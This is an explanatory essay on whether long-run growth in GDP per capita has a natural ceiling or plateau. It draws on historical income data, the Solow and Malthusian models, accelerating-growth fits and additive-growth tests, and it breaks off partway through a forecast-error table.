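# Whether long-run growth in GDP per capita has a natural ceiling or plateau

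## What would it mean for growth to have a ceiling or a plateau?

Economists mostly measure growth over decades or centuries by the rise in GDP per capita, also called income per person, which is the value of a year's production, corrected for inflation and divided by the population. For most of history, GDP per capita hardly changed. In the United States it then grew by around 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Most rich countries have grown more slowly since the 1970s than they did before. Economists disagree about whether this record reflects a natural limit, meaning one that follows from how growth works, or only the wars, policies and inventions of a particular period.

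A limit could apply to the growth rate of income per person or to its level. A growth-rate ceiling would cap how fast income could rise but still let it rise forever. If growth stayed at a ceiling of 2 percent a year, people would become about seven times richer every century. An income plateau is far more restrictive, because income per person would approach a fixed level and never pass it, so growth would fall to zero.

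### Comparing incomes across countries and centuries

*Global GDP over the long run*, from Our World in Data, defines GDP as the value added by all producers resident in a country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. A baker who buys a dollar's worth of flour and sells the bread for three dollars adds two dollars of value. This definition makes no deduction for machines that wear out or natural resources that run down, so a country's GDP can grow while it cuts down its forests.

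Comparisons of GDP per capita across countries and over time need to correct for inflation and for differences in living costs. A haircut or a month's rent costs far less in a poor country than in a rich one, even after converting prices at market exchange rates. Statisticians therefore use international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar buys in the United States. If a basket of goods costs 100 dollars in the United States and 4,000 rupees in India, then 4,000 rupees count as 100 international dollars, regardless of the market exchange rate.

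This gets harder across centuries, because someone has to choose which year's prices to use as the benchmark. The usual source for very long series is the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the database uses 1990 price comparisons for years up to 1990 and 2011 price comparisons for years from 2011, with a smooth adjustment in between. The choice affects how rich countries look relative to one another, and Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines the biases of three such benchmarks. An income figure for the year 1500 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

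Long-run charts usually have a ratio (or logarithmic) scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 2,000 to 4,000 dollars is as tall as the step from 32,000 to 64,000. Growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line on this scale. On an ordinary scale, it is a curve that stays low for a century and then rises steeply, which makes the recent past look special even though the rate hasn't changed. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016), a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, plots US income per person on a ratio scale. Income rises from about 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014 (at 2009 prices), and it stays close to a straight line that rises 2 percent a year.

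### Four paths that are easy to confuse

If an economy's income per person rises from $10,000 to $10,200 in the first year, growth that year is 2 percent, but income could follow very different paths after that.

- The percentage rate may stay constant. Each year's gain is then 2 percent of a larger base, and income after *t* years is 10,000 × 1.02^t.
- The gain may stay constant instead, at 200 dollars a year. This is additive growth: income is 10,000 + 200*t*, and the percentage rate falls as income rises.
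- Growth may die out. Suppose income can never pass 30,000 dollars, and each year closes 1 percent of the remaining gap. The first gain is again 200 dollars, and every later one is smaller.
- Growth may accelerate. In the table below the rate starts at 2 percent and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point every year.

| Path | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 150 years | Growth rate by then |
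|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 percent | 26,900 | 72,400 | 195,000 | 2 percent |
| Constant 200 dollars | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 percent |
| Plateau at 30,000 | 17,900 | 22,700 | 25,600 | 0.2 percent |
| Slowly rising rate | 30,300 | 117,500 | 580,000 | 3.5 percent |

The gap between the first two rows comes from compounding, or growth on top of earlier growth. The number of years income takes to double is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which gives 35 years at 2 percent and 140 at 0.5 percent. Small differences in the rate therefore matter a good deal. At 1.5 percent, the economy in the first row would reach about 93,000 dollars after 150 years, less than half of what it reaches at 2 percent.

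The second and third rows cause most of the confusion. In both, the percentage growth rate heads toward zero, and the curve flattens on a ratio scale. But additive growth has no plateau. Its rate falls only in inverse proportion to income, and income eventually passes any given level. A falling growth rate produces a plateau only if it falls so fast that the rates for all future years add up to a finite total. For example, if a rate of 2 percent itself shrinks by 2 percent a year, income levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level.

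Growth can also accelerate much faster than in the table. If the growth rate starts at 2 percent and doubles whenever income doubles, income reaches 20,000 dollars after 25 years and 50,000 after 40, and after 50 years the formula gives an infinite income. No real economy can do that, so the formula must fail before then, but economists use equations of this kind to describe the distant past, and some use them for the future. In the literature, "explosive growth" usually means growth of 30 percent a year or more, at which income doubles in under three years.

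Nobody can tell these paths apart over short periods. After ten years the economy with the constant rate has 12,190 dollars, the one with the constant gain 12,000, and the one bound for a plateau 11,910. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; this is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones) estimates how long it takes to distinguish the first two. If the underlying growth rate is known to be 2 percent at the start and measurement noise is about 1 percent, constant-rate and additive (constant-gain) forecasts take around ten years to differ by twice the noise. Forecasters do not know the underlying rate, so in practice it takes longer. The paper also argues that the US record fits the additive path better, but that claim needs separate evidence.

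### Where growth comes from

Growth accounting splits growth into its sources. It starts from a production function, an equation that links output to what goes into it:

Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines, software) and H is labour, measured in hours weighted by skill. The number α, between zero and one, measures how strongly output responds to capital; a third is a common value. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or how much output a given combination of capital and labour produces.

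Using the equation directly has a drawback. Better technology raises output, people save part of the extra output, and the savings become capital, so some of the credit due to technology goes to capital. Jones avoids this by rearranging the equation in terms of output per hour worked, with L for hours:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × Z

The first term depends on the ratio of capital to output, and the second on skill per hour. Z is TFP again, rescaled as A^(1/(1−α)) to include the extra capital that better technology brings. The growth rates of the three terms add up to the growth of output per hour. Jones puts this growth at 2.5 percent a year for US private business between 1948 and 2013, of which the capital-output ratio contributed 0.1 points, skills 0.3 and TFP 2.0 (rounding accounts for the rest). GDP per capita is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per inhabitant, which can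 rise for a while as more people take jobs, but not forever.

Earlier calculations gave a similar result. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, found in 1957 that US output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that about seven-eighths of the increase came from technical change in a broad sense. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow also reports later estimates by Edward Denison for 1929 to 1982. Output per person employed grew by 1.7 percent a year in that period, and Denison credited 64 percent of the growth to advancing knowledge and 30 percent to education.

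Such figures are uncertain because nobody observes TFP directly. It is whatever remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so it includes measurement errors, better or worse use of existing resources, and anything else the calculation leaves out. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a measure of our ignorance. The method also relies on market prices as a rough guide to what each input contributes. Solow asked his audience to take the results only as a qualitative truth with some guide to orders of magnitude.

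Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) projects that yearly gains in living standards will keep getting larger while the growth rate converges to zero. Both are possible because, in the paper, TFP rather than income grows by a constant amount. With α at a third, the rescaled TFP, Z, is TFP raised to the power 1.5, so as TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, Z goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2 to 8. The steps grow (1.8, 2.4, 2.8), but each is a smaller percentage of the level before it.

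### Why saving alone ends in a plateau

One well-understood route to a plateau involves capital. In the 1940s the standard growth model came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who treated the ratio of capital to output as a technical constant. If each dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital, saving 12 percent of income supports growth of 4 percent, and saving 24 percent supports 8. This implied that poor countries with spare labour could double their growth by doubling their saving. Solow found this implausible, and his model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) lets the ratio vary.

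In the simplest version, with *y* for output per worker and *k* for capital per worker:

y = A × k^α

change in k per year = s × y − (n + δ) × k

People save a share *s* of output, which adds to capital per worker, while wear and tear (δ) and growth in the workforce (n) reduce it. Because α is below one, returns to capital diminish, so a second computer for the same office worker adds less than the first. Output and saving rise more slowly than the capital stock, while wear and tear rises in proportion to it. Eventually all saving goes into replacing old machines and equipping new workers, and capital and income per worker stop growing.

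If α is a third and n + δ is 6 percent a year, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output settles where capital is 20/6, or 3.3, times yearly output. That is close to the ratio of about 3 that Jones gives for all US capital. If the economy doubles its saving rate to 40 percent, the ratio climbs toward 6.7 and income per worker eventually rises by a factor of √2, or 41 percent. Income per worker grows 2 percent a year at first, but growth slows to about 0.7 percent after 17 years and below 0.2 percent after 50 as the economy approaches its higher plateau.

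Lasting growth needs A to keep rising. Each improvement raises the output from existing capital, which raises saving and moves the plateau up again. If A grows at a steady rate, so does income per worker. In Solow's words, permanent growth of output per unit of labour "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense". He added technical progress because a model without it would have constant income per person in the long run, and so could hardly describe industrial capitalism. But the original model doesn't explain why A grows. A ceiling or plateau in a modern economy would have to come from whatever governs technical progress, which most later theories try to explain.

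One way around the result is to drop the assumption of diminishing returns to capital. In AK models, α equals one, output is proportional to capital, and higher saving raises growth permanently. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow objected that this works only if the returns are exactly constant, and he saw neither good evidence nor a convincing theoretical reason for that. He is right mathematically, but the practical difference shrinks as α approaches one. At an α of 0.9, with n + δ still at 6 percent, doubling the saving rate still leads to a plateau, but one 512 times higher. The economy takes about 90 years to cover half the distance (in logarithms). The value of α therefore matters a great deal for what would happen if machines did all the work.

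Solow also suspected, in his addendum, that growth theorists strained too hard to explain a steady exponential rate, which might be "merely a convenient approximation to a segment of such a time-path". If he was right, the straight line on the ratio scale need not continue, and a bend in it would need no special explanation.

### Countries at the frontier and countries behind it

A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it can grow only as fast as that technology improves. Economists conventionally treat the United States as the frontier for much of the last century. A poorer country can grow faster, because it can adopt methods that already exist elsewhere and build up capital from a low base. This catch-up growth is inherently temporary. A country with a fifth of the frontier's income that grows 6 percent a year, against 2 percent at the frontier, catches up in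 about 42 years. Its growth then has to fall to 2 percent, but that slowdown is not evidence for or against a limit on growth in general.

Saving plays a larger part in catching up than the simple model allows, because new technology often arrives inside new machines, which Solow called embodiment. He cites a working paper in which Edward Wolff found that, across seven large economies between 1880 and 1979, technical progress was faster where investment was faster. One reading is that all seven had access to the same inventions and the heavy investors adopted them soonest. Solow liked that reading but conceded that causation could run the other way, since investment is most profitable where technology is already advancing quickly. Denison had found that embodiment explained nothing in the US data. Even if the effect is real, it helps economies approach the frontier faster but does not change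 the frontier's long-run growth rate.

The growth of the richest countries is the main evidence on whether growth has a ceiling. World averages combine growth in these countries with catch-up growth in poorer ones, so rapid growth in a large poor country can raise the average for decades while growth in the richest countries slows.

### What depends on the answer

A difference of half a percentage point in yearly growth makes a large difference to income within one working life. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, regularly projects the effects of faster and slower growth. *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*, a summary by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, gives the results for 2054. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows half a percentage point a year faster than in the baseline,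 yearly income per person is $20,800 higher. If it grows half a point slower, income is $17,400 lower.

Public debt is just as sensitive, because tax revenue and GDP both grow with productivity. In the baseline of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy and the Budget*, US federal debt rises from 98 percent of GDP in 2023 to 181 percent in 2053. It would reach 137 percent if productivity growth were half a percentage point faster, and 228 percent if it were half a point slower. A government that plans on 2 percent growth when the economy is on an additive path will borrow too much, and the mistake won't be obvious in any single year.

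Expectations about AI's effect on growth vary much more widely. The baseline in CBO (2026) includes faster productivity growth as businesses adopt generative AI. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the increase at only 0.1 percentage points. Economists who take explosive growth seriously are discussing growth rates of about 30 percent a year.

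## How fast did incomes grow before and after the Industrial Revolution?

Angus Maddison estimated that world income per person did not rise between the years 1 and 1000 and rose by only about half between 1000 and 1820, according to the OECD's summary of his book *The World Economy*. Since 1820, it has risen more than twelvefold.

The growth rates after 1820 in the table below are calculated from income levels in an OECD chapter by Bolt and van Zanden, who extended the 2020 release of the Maddison Project Database to 2016. The newest release, described in *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries up to 2022. For the world as a whole, the two hardly differ. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) puts the rise in world income per person between 1820 and 2020 at 1,271 percent, or 1.3 percent a year, and the chapter's tables also give 1.3 percent.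 Economic historians usually divide the twentieth century at 1913 and 1973, but the chapter's tables have only round years.

| Period | World | Britain | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1000–1820 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| 1820–1870 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1870–1900 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1950–1970 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
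| 1970–2016 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

*Growth of GDP per capita, percent a year.*

Growth after 1820 was at first slow by later standards. Britain industrialised first, yet its income per person grew only about 1 percent a year in the decades when it led the world. The fastest growth came between 1950 and 1970, when Japan and much of Europe were catching up with the United States.

Whether world growth slowed between the 1960s and the 2000s depends on how countries are weighted. Bolt and van Zanden weight each country's growth by its share of world GDP in one series and by its population in another. The GDP-weighted rate peaked at 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s and was 2.9 percent in the 2000s. The population-weighted rate rose from 3.5 percent in the 1960s to 4.2 percent in the 2000s, the highest on record. The average person's country was therefore growing faster than before, but only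 because large poor countries were catching up.

### How economists estimate incomes before official statistics

No country's official statistics cover all the components of GDP before 1900, according to notes from the database's producers reproduced by Our World in Data. Historians have to reconstruct the figures, which they do in two main ways.

The better way to estimate early incomes is to add up output sector by sector. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues did this for England from the 1270s onward, using records such as manorial accounts, tithe files and customs accounts. Few countries have enough surviving records to do this. A few old tax surveys also allow direct estimates for single years, including England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514.

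Elsewhere, historians estimate output indirectly from wages and the size of towns. Suppose farming makes up 80 of an economy's 100 units of output per person, and real wages then rise by 20 percent. If food demand rises by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, people eat 8 percent more. With little trade in food, farm output per person must also have risen by 8 percent, to about 86. If historians infer from the growth of towns that the non-farm share of output rose from 20 to 25 percent, total output per person is 86/0.75, or about 115.

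Each step in estimating past incomes can introduce errors. Daily wages may rise because labourers work fewer days, so their yearly income rises less than the daily wage. Maddison's *HS–8* (2003), the notes to his tables for the years 1 to 2001, reports a test by Jan Luiten van Zanden that compared Java with the Netherlands in the 1820s. Java's GDP per capita was about a third of the Dutch level, but wages, food consumption and people's heights showed a narrower gap.

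Estimates of historical incomes have improved a great deal. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations from before 1820, and the 2023 release has almost 2,800. Bolt and van Zanden also grade the quality of each region's data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (various proxies). Western Europe gets a 3 for 1820 and a 2 for 1870, while sub-Saharan Africa still gets a 4 for 1920. Every region gets a 1 from 1950 on, though they consider the later African figures comparatively weak too.

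### What the price benchmark changes

Switching from 1990 to 2011 prices multiplies a country's entire series by a single factor. This leaves the country's growth rates unchanged but changes its income relative to other countries and its weight in the world total. Because oil was expensive in 2011, using that year's prices makes Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, which is absurd. China's income in 2011 is 23 percent lower with 2011 prices than with 1990 prices.

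Bolt and van Zanden tested three benchmarks against independent comparisons of countries' incomes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The 1990 prices accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in those comparisons, while the 2011 prices and a method that combines many benchmark years each accounted for about 57 percent. They also counted estimates below subsistence, which are implausible because no population can live on so little for long. The 1990 prices produced 184 of these out of 17,872, the 2011 prices 312, and the combined method 386. Because the 1990 prices did better on both tests, the database still uses them for the distant past.

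One correction changes growth rates in the richest countries. New evidence showed that income per person in the United States was 26 percent above Britain's in 1907–09, which did not match the old series, so one country's figures had to be adjusted. In the OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden adjusted the American series between 1908 and 1950, which lowers American growth in those years. In the 2023 release they adjusted the British series instead, which should raise British growth. They leave it to future research to decide whether that choice is right. The chapter's tables give American growth of about 1.7 percent a year from 1870 to 2016, while Charles Jones reports 2 percent from other data. The adjustment to the American series probably explains part of this gap, which is large enough to matter when testing whether growth stays at a fixed rate.

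### Why income stayed near a plateau

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the classic explanation of the flat stretch in 1798. When income rises above what people need to live, more children survive and the population grows. The extra people have to farm the same land, so each adds less than the one before, and income falls back. In symbols, with *y* for income per person, A for technology, X for land and N for population:

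y = A × (X/N)^β

Here β measures how strongly output depends on land. Suppose it is one half. If technology doubles, income doubles at first, but the population then grows until it is four times as large and income has returned to its original level. If a plague kills a third of the population, the survivors' income rises by about 22 percent, and the gain disappears as the population recovers. Diminishing returns produce the plateau, as in Solow's model of saving, but here they are returns to labour on a fixed amount of land.

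The height of this plateau depends on births and deaths, not on technology. A society where people marry late and have fewer children can stay richer than its neighbours for centuries without having better technology. Technology can also advance a long way without raising income per person much. According to the OECD's summary, the world's population grew fourfold between 1000 and 1820 while income per person rose by half. With β at one half and land fixed, these figures imply that technology roughly tripled, and that about three-quarters of the growth in total output (in logarithms) went to supporting more people.

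Latin America is the clearest case on a continental scale. Income per person there rose from the sixteenth century. Bolt and van Zanden attribute the rise mainly to the catastrophic fall in population after the European conquest, and partly to new crops and livestock. Some of the gains disappeared after 1750, when the population began to grow again.

In the equation, income per person grows at the rate of technical progress minus β times population growth, so the trap could end if technology improved faster than population growth could offset. Before 1820 technology improved by perhaps 0.13 percent a year, and population growth of 0.27 percent would cancel that. If technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent a year to hold income down, but world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968. People in richer countries also began having fewer children,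 which reversed the feedback from income to population. The only long plateau in the historical record therefore has a known cause, which no longer operates in rich countries and would return only if population again grew with income.

### Growth that stalled

The Malthusian model oversimplifies the history of some places. Broadberry, Guan and Li estimated Chinese income back to 980 and found that living standards under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) were the highest in the world. Later dynasties did not improve on them. The three researchers and a second team working independently both found that Chinese income per person fell by about a third in the eighteenth century and then hardly changed in the nineteenth.

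Northern Italy was rich in 1300. Paolo Malanima's "The long decline of a leading economy" reconstructs its output up to 1913. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that Italian income per person was still growing by only 0.1 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, while British income was growing ten times as fast.

Holland's growth before the Industrial Revolution is contested. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that income per person around the North Sea tripled between 1347 and 1820, or about 0.2 percent a year, mostly before there were many factories. But Holland's own accounts show income per person peaking in the 1590s, and in 1800–07 it was only about 4 percent above that peak. Its growth after the Black Death can therefore be read as slow progress over centuries, or as one burst that ended in the 1590s and was followed by two centuries of stagnation. The English series is also ambiguous. Income and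 population do not seem to have grown strongly at the same time before about 1750, so an earlier rise in income could be the Malthusian response to a smaller population.

Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) assembled yearly income series for several European economies and rejected the older view that incomes were simply stagnant before the Industrial Revolution. Bursts of growth may have left the long-run average flat because economies also shrank often. If income rises or falls by 1.5 percent each year, an economy that shrinks in half of all years ends up about where it started. One that shrinks in a fifth of years grows by 0.9 percent a year on average, even though its good years are no better. On this view, growth increased after 1800 partly because bad years became rarer.

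The share of people living in towns can be used to check estimates of income growth before 1800 without relying on wages. According to Maddison's notes, the share of Western Europeans living in towns of more than 10,000 people rose from virtually zero in 1000 to 10.6 percent in 1800, while China's share rose from 3 to 3.8 percent. A larger share of people in towns means that farmers produced a larger surplus. Western European incomes therefore grew before 1800, though the gain was tiny next to what followed.

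### Has total output been accelerating all along?

So far this has been about output per person. Total world output looks different, because before 1800 it grew mainly through population, and its growth has risen enormously over the long run. Several writers have argued that it follows one law from prehistory onward. The simplest form is:

g = a × Y^B

where *g* is the growth rate of total output Y (or of population) and *a* is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, 1/(B × g) years ahead. At a growth rate of 3 percent that is 33 years away if B is 1, and about 61 years if B is 0.55.

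Michael Kremer gave an economic reason in a 1993 paper on population since one million B.C. He combined Malthus's theory with the idea that more people produce more ideas. If income always returns to subsistence, the equation in the section on Malthus gives the population that a given technology can feed, and population grows at 1/β times the rate of technical progress. If each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use every invention, the rate of technical progress is proportional to population. Together, these imply that the population growth rate is also proportional to population, which is the case B = 1.

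In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a curve fitted to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate has roughly halved since 1968, so the curve stopped fitting within a decade of its publication.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applies the same idea to total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks so that plagues and booms can push the economy off its path. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. In his fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years, which he takes as a sign that the model must break down before then. He concludes that the human economy has tended to be unstable and could either explode or collapse.

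The world economy has recently grown much more slowly than this curve implies. With B at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) rejected a single growth law and fitted a few periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. In his preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The industrial rate is much faster than any measured growth, which Hanson attributes to a slow shift to industry that was still under way. If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, output would double every two weeks or so.

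His model fits his 54 data points much better than a smooth curve that reaches infinity, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent. But a better fit was expected because his model has more adjustable numbers. A fairer test is to use only data up to 1900 and predict growth from then to 2000. His simpler version, with four periods of steady growth, predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold. It also dated the next jump poorly, since two of the three dates it suggested, 1976 and 1996, had passed before he finished the paper's 2000 revision.

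### One break or a continuous acceleration?

The rival view is that growth changed once, around 1800. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which maintains the Maddison data, describes pockets of growth before 1820 and an acceleration of the world economy only afterwards. If that is right, there is no trend in growth rates before 1800 to extrapolate, and growth since then follows a new pattern that need not speed up further.

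Roodman's own checks lend some support to the idea that the nineteenth century broke with the past, and he concludes that it did. He fitted his model to the data available at each date and calculated how likely the next observation was. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. A model of smooth acceleration should not underestimate output three times in a row. At all four dates since 1990, output grew more slowly than the model predicted.

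Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* challenged the smooth version by testing and rejecting B = 1. Roodman replied in the comments that B = 1 was the wrong target, because any B above zero gives accelerating growth and eventually an explosion. His own estimate for output lies well between zero and one. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but any estimate of B is only as reliable as its data, and for most of the period those data are not measurements of output.

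Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people times $400 each, Maddison's figure for subsistence. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who derived output from population by assuming a fixed relation between the two. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth in DeLong's series rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but for the early millennia that result describes population estimates, not measured output. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled those estimates, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

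Maddison was equally open about his own guesses. An EH.Net review of *The World Economy* quotes his assumptions that income in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, and that income in Canada, Australia and New Zealand was $400 a head in 1500, 1600 and 1700. According to the OECD's *World Population, GDP and GDP Per Capita Before 1820*, his first world estimates for the years before 1820 were rough, and he made them mainly to show the acceleration that came later. Because his series assumes subsistence income in places, evidence that people lived at subsistence has to come from the newer reconstructions based on wages, urbanization and farm output.

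Some of the argument survives these doubts. If the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and about a billion in 1800, population grew by an average of 0.05 percent a year. Even if the starting population was twice as large, the average is still 0.04 percent, and population later grew by 2 percent a year. So growth of total output did accelerate enormously. The data are much weaker on whether it accelerated smoothly. Maddison's figures imply that world population grew by about 0.04 percent a year over the ten thousand years before the year 1, but by only 0.015 percent a year over the next thousand years, when the economy was larger than ever before. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky still considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

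The ambiguity matters less for income per person than it first seems. Before 1800, total output accelerated because better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas, but income per person did not accelerate with it. After 1800 income per person rose too, and once people responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, the link from output to population in the loop Kremer described was broken. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume. Unless something replaces the link from output to population, we could not use even a perfect fit to the last twelve thousand years to work out how fast income per person can grow now.

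## Is growth in the richest countries held to about 2 percent a year?

The US growth record is the best evidence for a ceiling near 2 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) shows that income per person has stayed close to a trend of 2 percent annual growth from the 1870s to the present.

When the line begins, Thomas Edison was only starting to experiment with electric lighting. Americans later adopted internal combustion engines, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet, and the growth rate looks much the same before and after each of them. Jones's most vivid example is computing, according to the blog Conversable Economist, which quotes the essay at length. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, a rise of more than 40 percent a year, while income per person kept growing at its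 usual pace.

### How far the United States strayed from the line

Over shorter periods, growth was often far from 2 percent. US income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, which left it about a third below where 2 percent annual growth would have taken it. It rebounded in the late 1930s and during the Second World War. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, growth averaged 1.3 percent a year in the first half of the twentieth century, compared with 1.7 percent since 1870. Over fifty years, the slower rate left income 18 percent lower than growth at 1.7 percent would have, although some of that shortfall comes from their revision of the American series.

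Long averages are also less precise than they look. Philippon reports that annual US TFP growth had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points before the Second World War and 1.5 points after it. If one year's shock doesn't carry over to the next, a fifty-year average from the earlier period would miss the true rate by more than 0.7 points about a third of the time. We therefore can't tell whether the underlying rate in 1900 was 1.5 or 2 percent.

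Free Range Stats' *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) charts nine countries since 1900, each with a line joining the first observation to the last. Such a line meets the data at both ends whatever happened in between, so that match doesn't show that growth was steady. The New Deal and the Second World War strongly boosted the American economy, while the war brought destruction to Denmark. Britain recovered badly from the First World War and then grew faster until the early 2000s.

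Philippon also fitted an exponential curve, which has a constant growth rate, to US GDP per capita since 1890. By the end of the series it was off by about $8,000, or 13 percent of the actual figure, an error that is hard to see on a ratio scale. A quadratic curve, whose growth rate falls over time, fitted slightly better. He concludes that a good fit to past data is nearly useless for choosing between growth models, and that only forecasts of later years can distinguish them.

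### Earlier leaders grew more slowly

Before the United States became the richest economy, the countries that held that position did not grow at 2 percent a year. Britain grew at about 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century.

Philippon uses GDP per capita to estimate British total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of technology, back to 1600. In his series, TFP hardly moves until about 1650, then rises by a small fixed amount each year, and after about 1830 by an amount four times as large. His figures for 1830 to 1914 imply growth in income per person of about 0.9 percent a year. The method assumes people worked the same hours throughout, so part of the increase after 1650 may reflect longer hours rather than better technology.

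British growth of about 1 percent a year in the half century before 1870 did not turn out to be a ceiling for the next leading economy, though an economist at the time could have taken it for one. The United States was already growing faster, and it had overtaken Britain by the early twentieth century.

### Countries that grew faster were catching up

Growth well above 2 percent has been common, but mostly in countries behind the frontier. Japan's income per person grew by about 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 1 percent a year after 1990. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) puts China's income per person at 2.6 percent of the American level in 1978 and 30 percent in 2023, which means it grew an average of more than 5 percentage points a year faster than American income per person.

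The three economists compare the East Asian countries from the year each reached Japan's 1950 income of $3,138 (in 2021 prices). Taiwan reached it in 1961, South Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. Almost thirty years later, China's income was nearly the same as Japan's and Taiwan's had been at that stage, while South Korea's had been somewhat higher. But China was further behind the United States than the others had been at that stage, because American income had kept rising.

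Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues project growth with a standard model in which households choose how much to save. American technology improves at a constant rate, and Chinese technology approaches some fraction of the American level. In all the earlier East Asian miracle economies, productivity gained on the American level more and more slowly after the boom years. If China follows the same pattern, its income per person will be about 38 percent of the American level in 2100. That rise from 30 percent over 77 years requires growth only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than America's. By 2034, China's total output would be growing more slowly than America's, partly because its population is shrinking.

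Countries can therefore stop catching up while still far behind the frontier. The three economists note that Western Europe also stopped gaining on the United States in the late 1980s, and that several of its countries fell further behind in the 2010s.

In a 2016 column for VoxEU, the economist Robert Barro describes convergence with two regularities, both of about 2 percent. In the long run, each country's GDP per capita grows by about 2 percent a year. A country that is below its own long-run path also closes about 2 percent of the gap each year, which economists have nicknamed the iron law of convergence. With *y* for income and *y\** for the long-run path, the two rules combine to give roughly:

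growth = 2% + 2% × ln(y\*/y)

A country whose GDP per capita is a quarter of the level on its long-run path grows by 2 + 2 × 1.39, or 4.8 percent a year, where 1.39 is the gap in logarithms. After 35 years, half of that gap is left and growth has slowed to 3.4 percent. Barro finds that the path is higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, more openness to trade, longer life expectancy, lower fertility, more saving and lower inflation.

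China has not fitted these rules well. Barro's model implied growth of 4.9 percent a year between 1960 and 1990, but the economy grew by 2.5 percent, which he blames on communist policies. After 1990 the model implied 4.6 percent and China grew by 7.5 percent. He forecast 3.5 percent for 2015 to 2020 and thought that growth above 5 percent could not last much longer. Growth did slow, but officially reported growth stayed around 6 percent until 2019.

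Countries that have caught up with the frontier grow at its rate, whatever that is. So even if all countries end up growing at about 2 percent a year, they don't provide dozens of separate pieces of evidence for a ceiling on how fast the frontier can move.

### A constant rate or a constant gain?

If the United States has followed an additive path, there is no constant growth rate to explain. Philippon tests for an additive path using John Fernald's estimates for the US business sector and estimates by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019.

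Thomas Philippon's "Additive Growth" compares two forecasts of US total factor productivity (TFP) based only on data from 1947 to 1983. One assumes a constant percentage growth rate and the other a constant yearly gain, and both fit those years equally well. Over the next 36 years, actual TFP stayed close to the constant-gain forecast and fell far short of the constant-rate one. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout, so its growth rate fell from 2.45 percent in 1947 to about 0.9 percent by 2019.

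A harder test covers the whole record. Each year, forecasters update their estimate of the trend, giving 5 percent weight to the latest change and 95 percent to their previous estimate, and then project TFP ten or twenty years ahead.

| Sample | Years ahead | Additive error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
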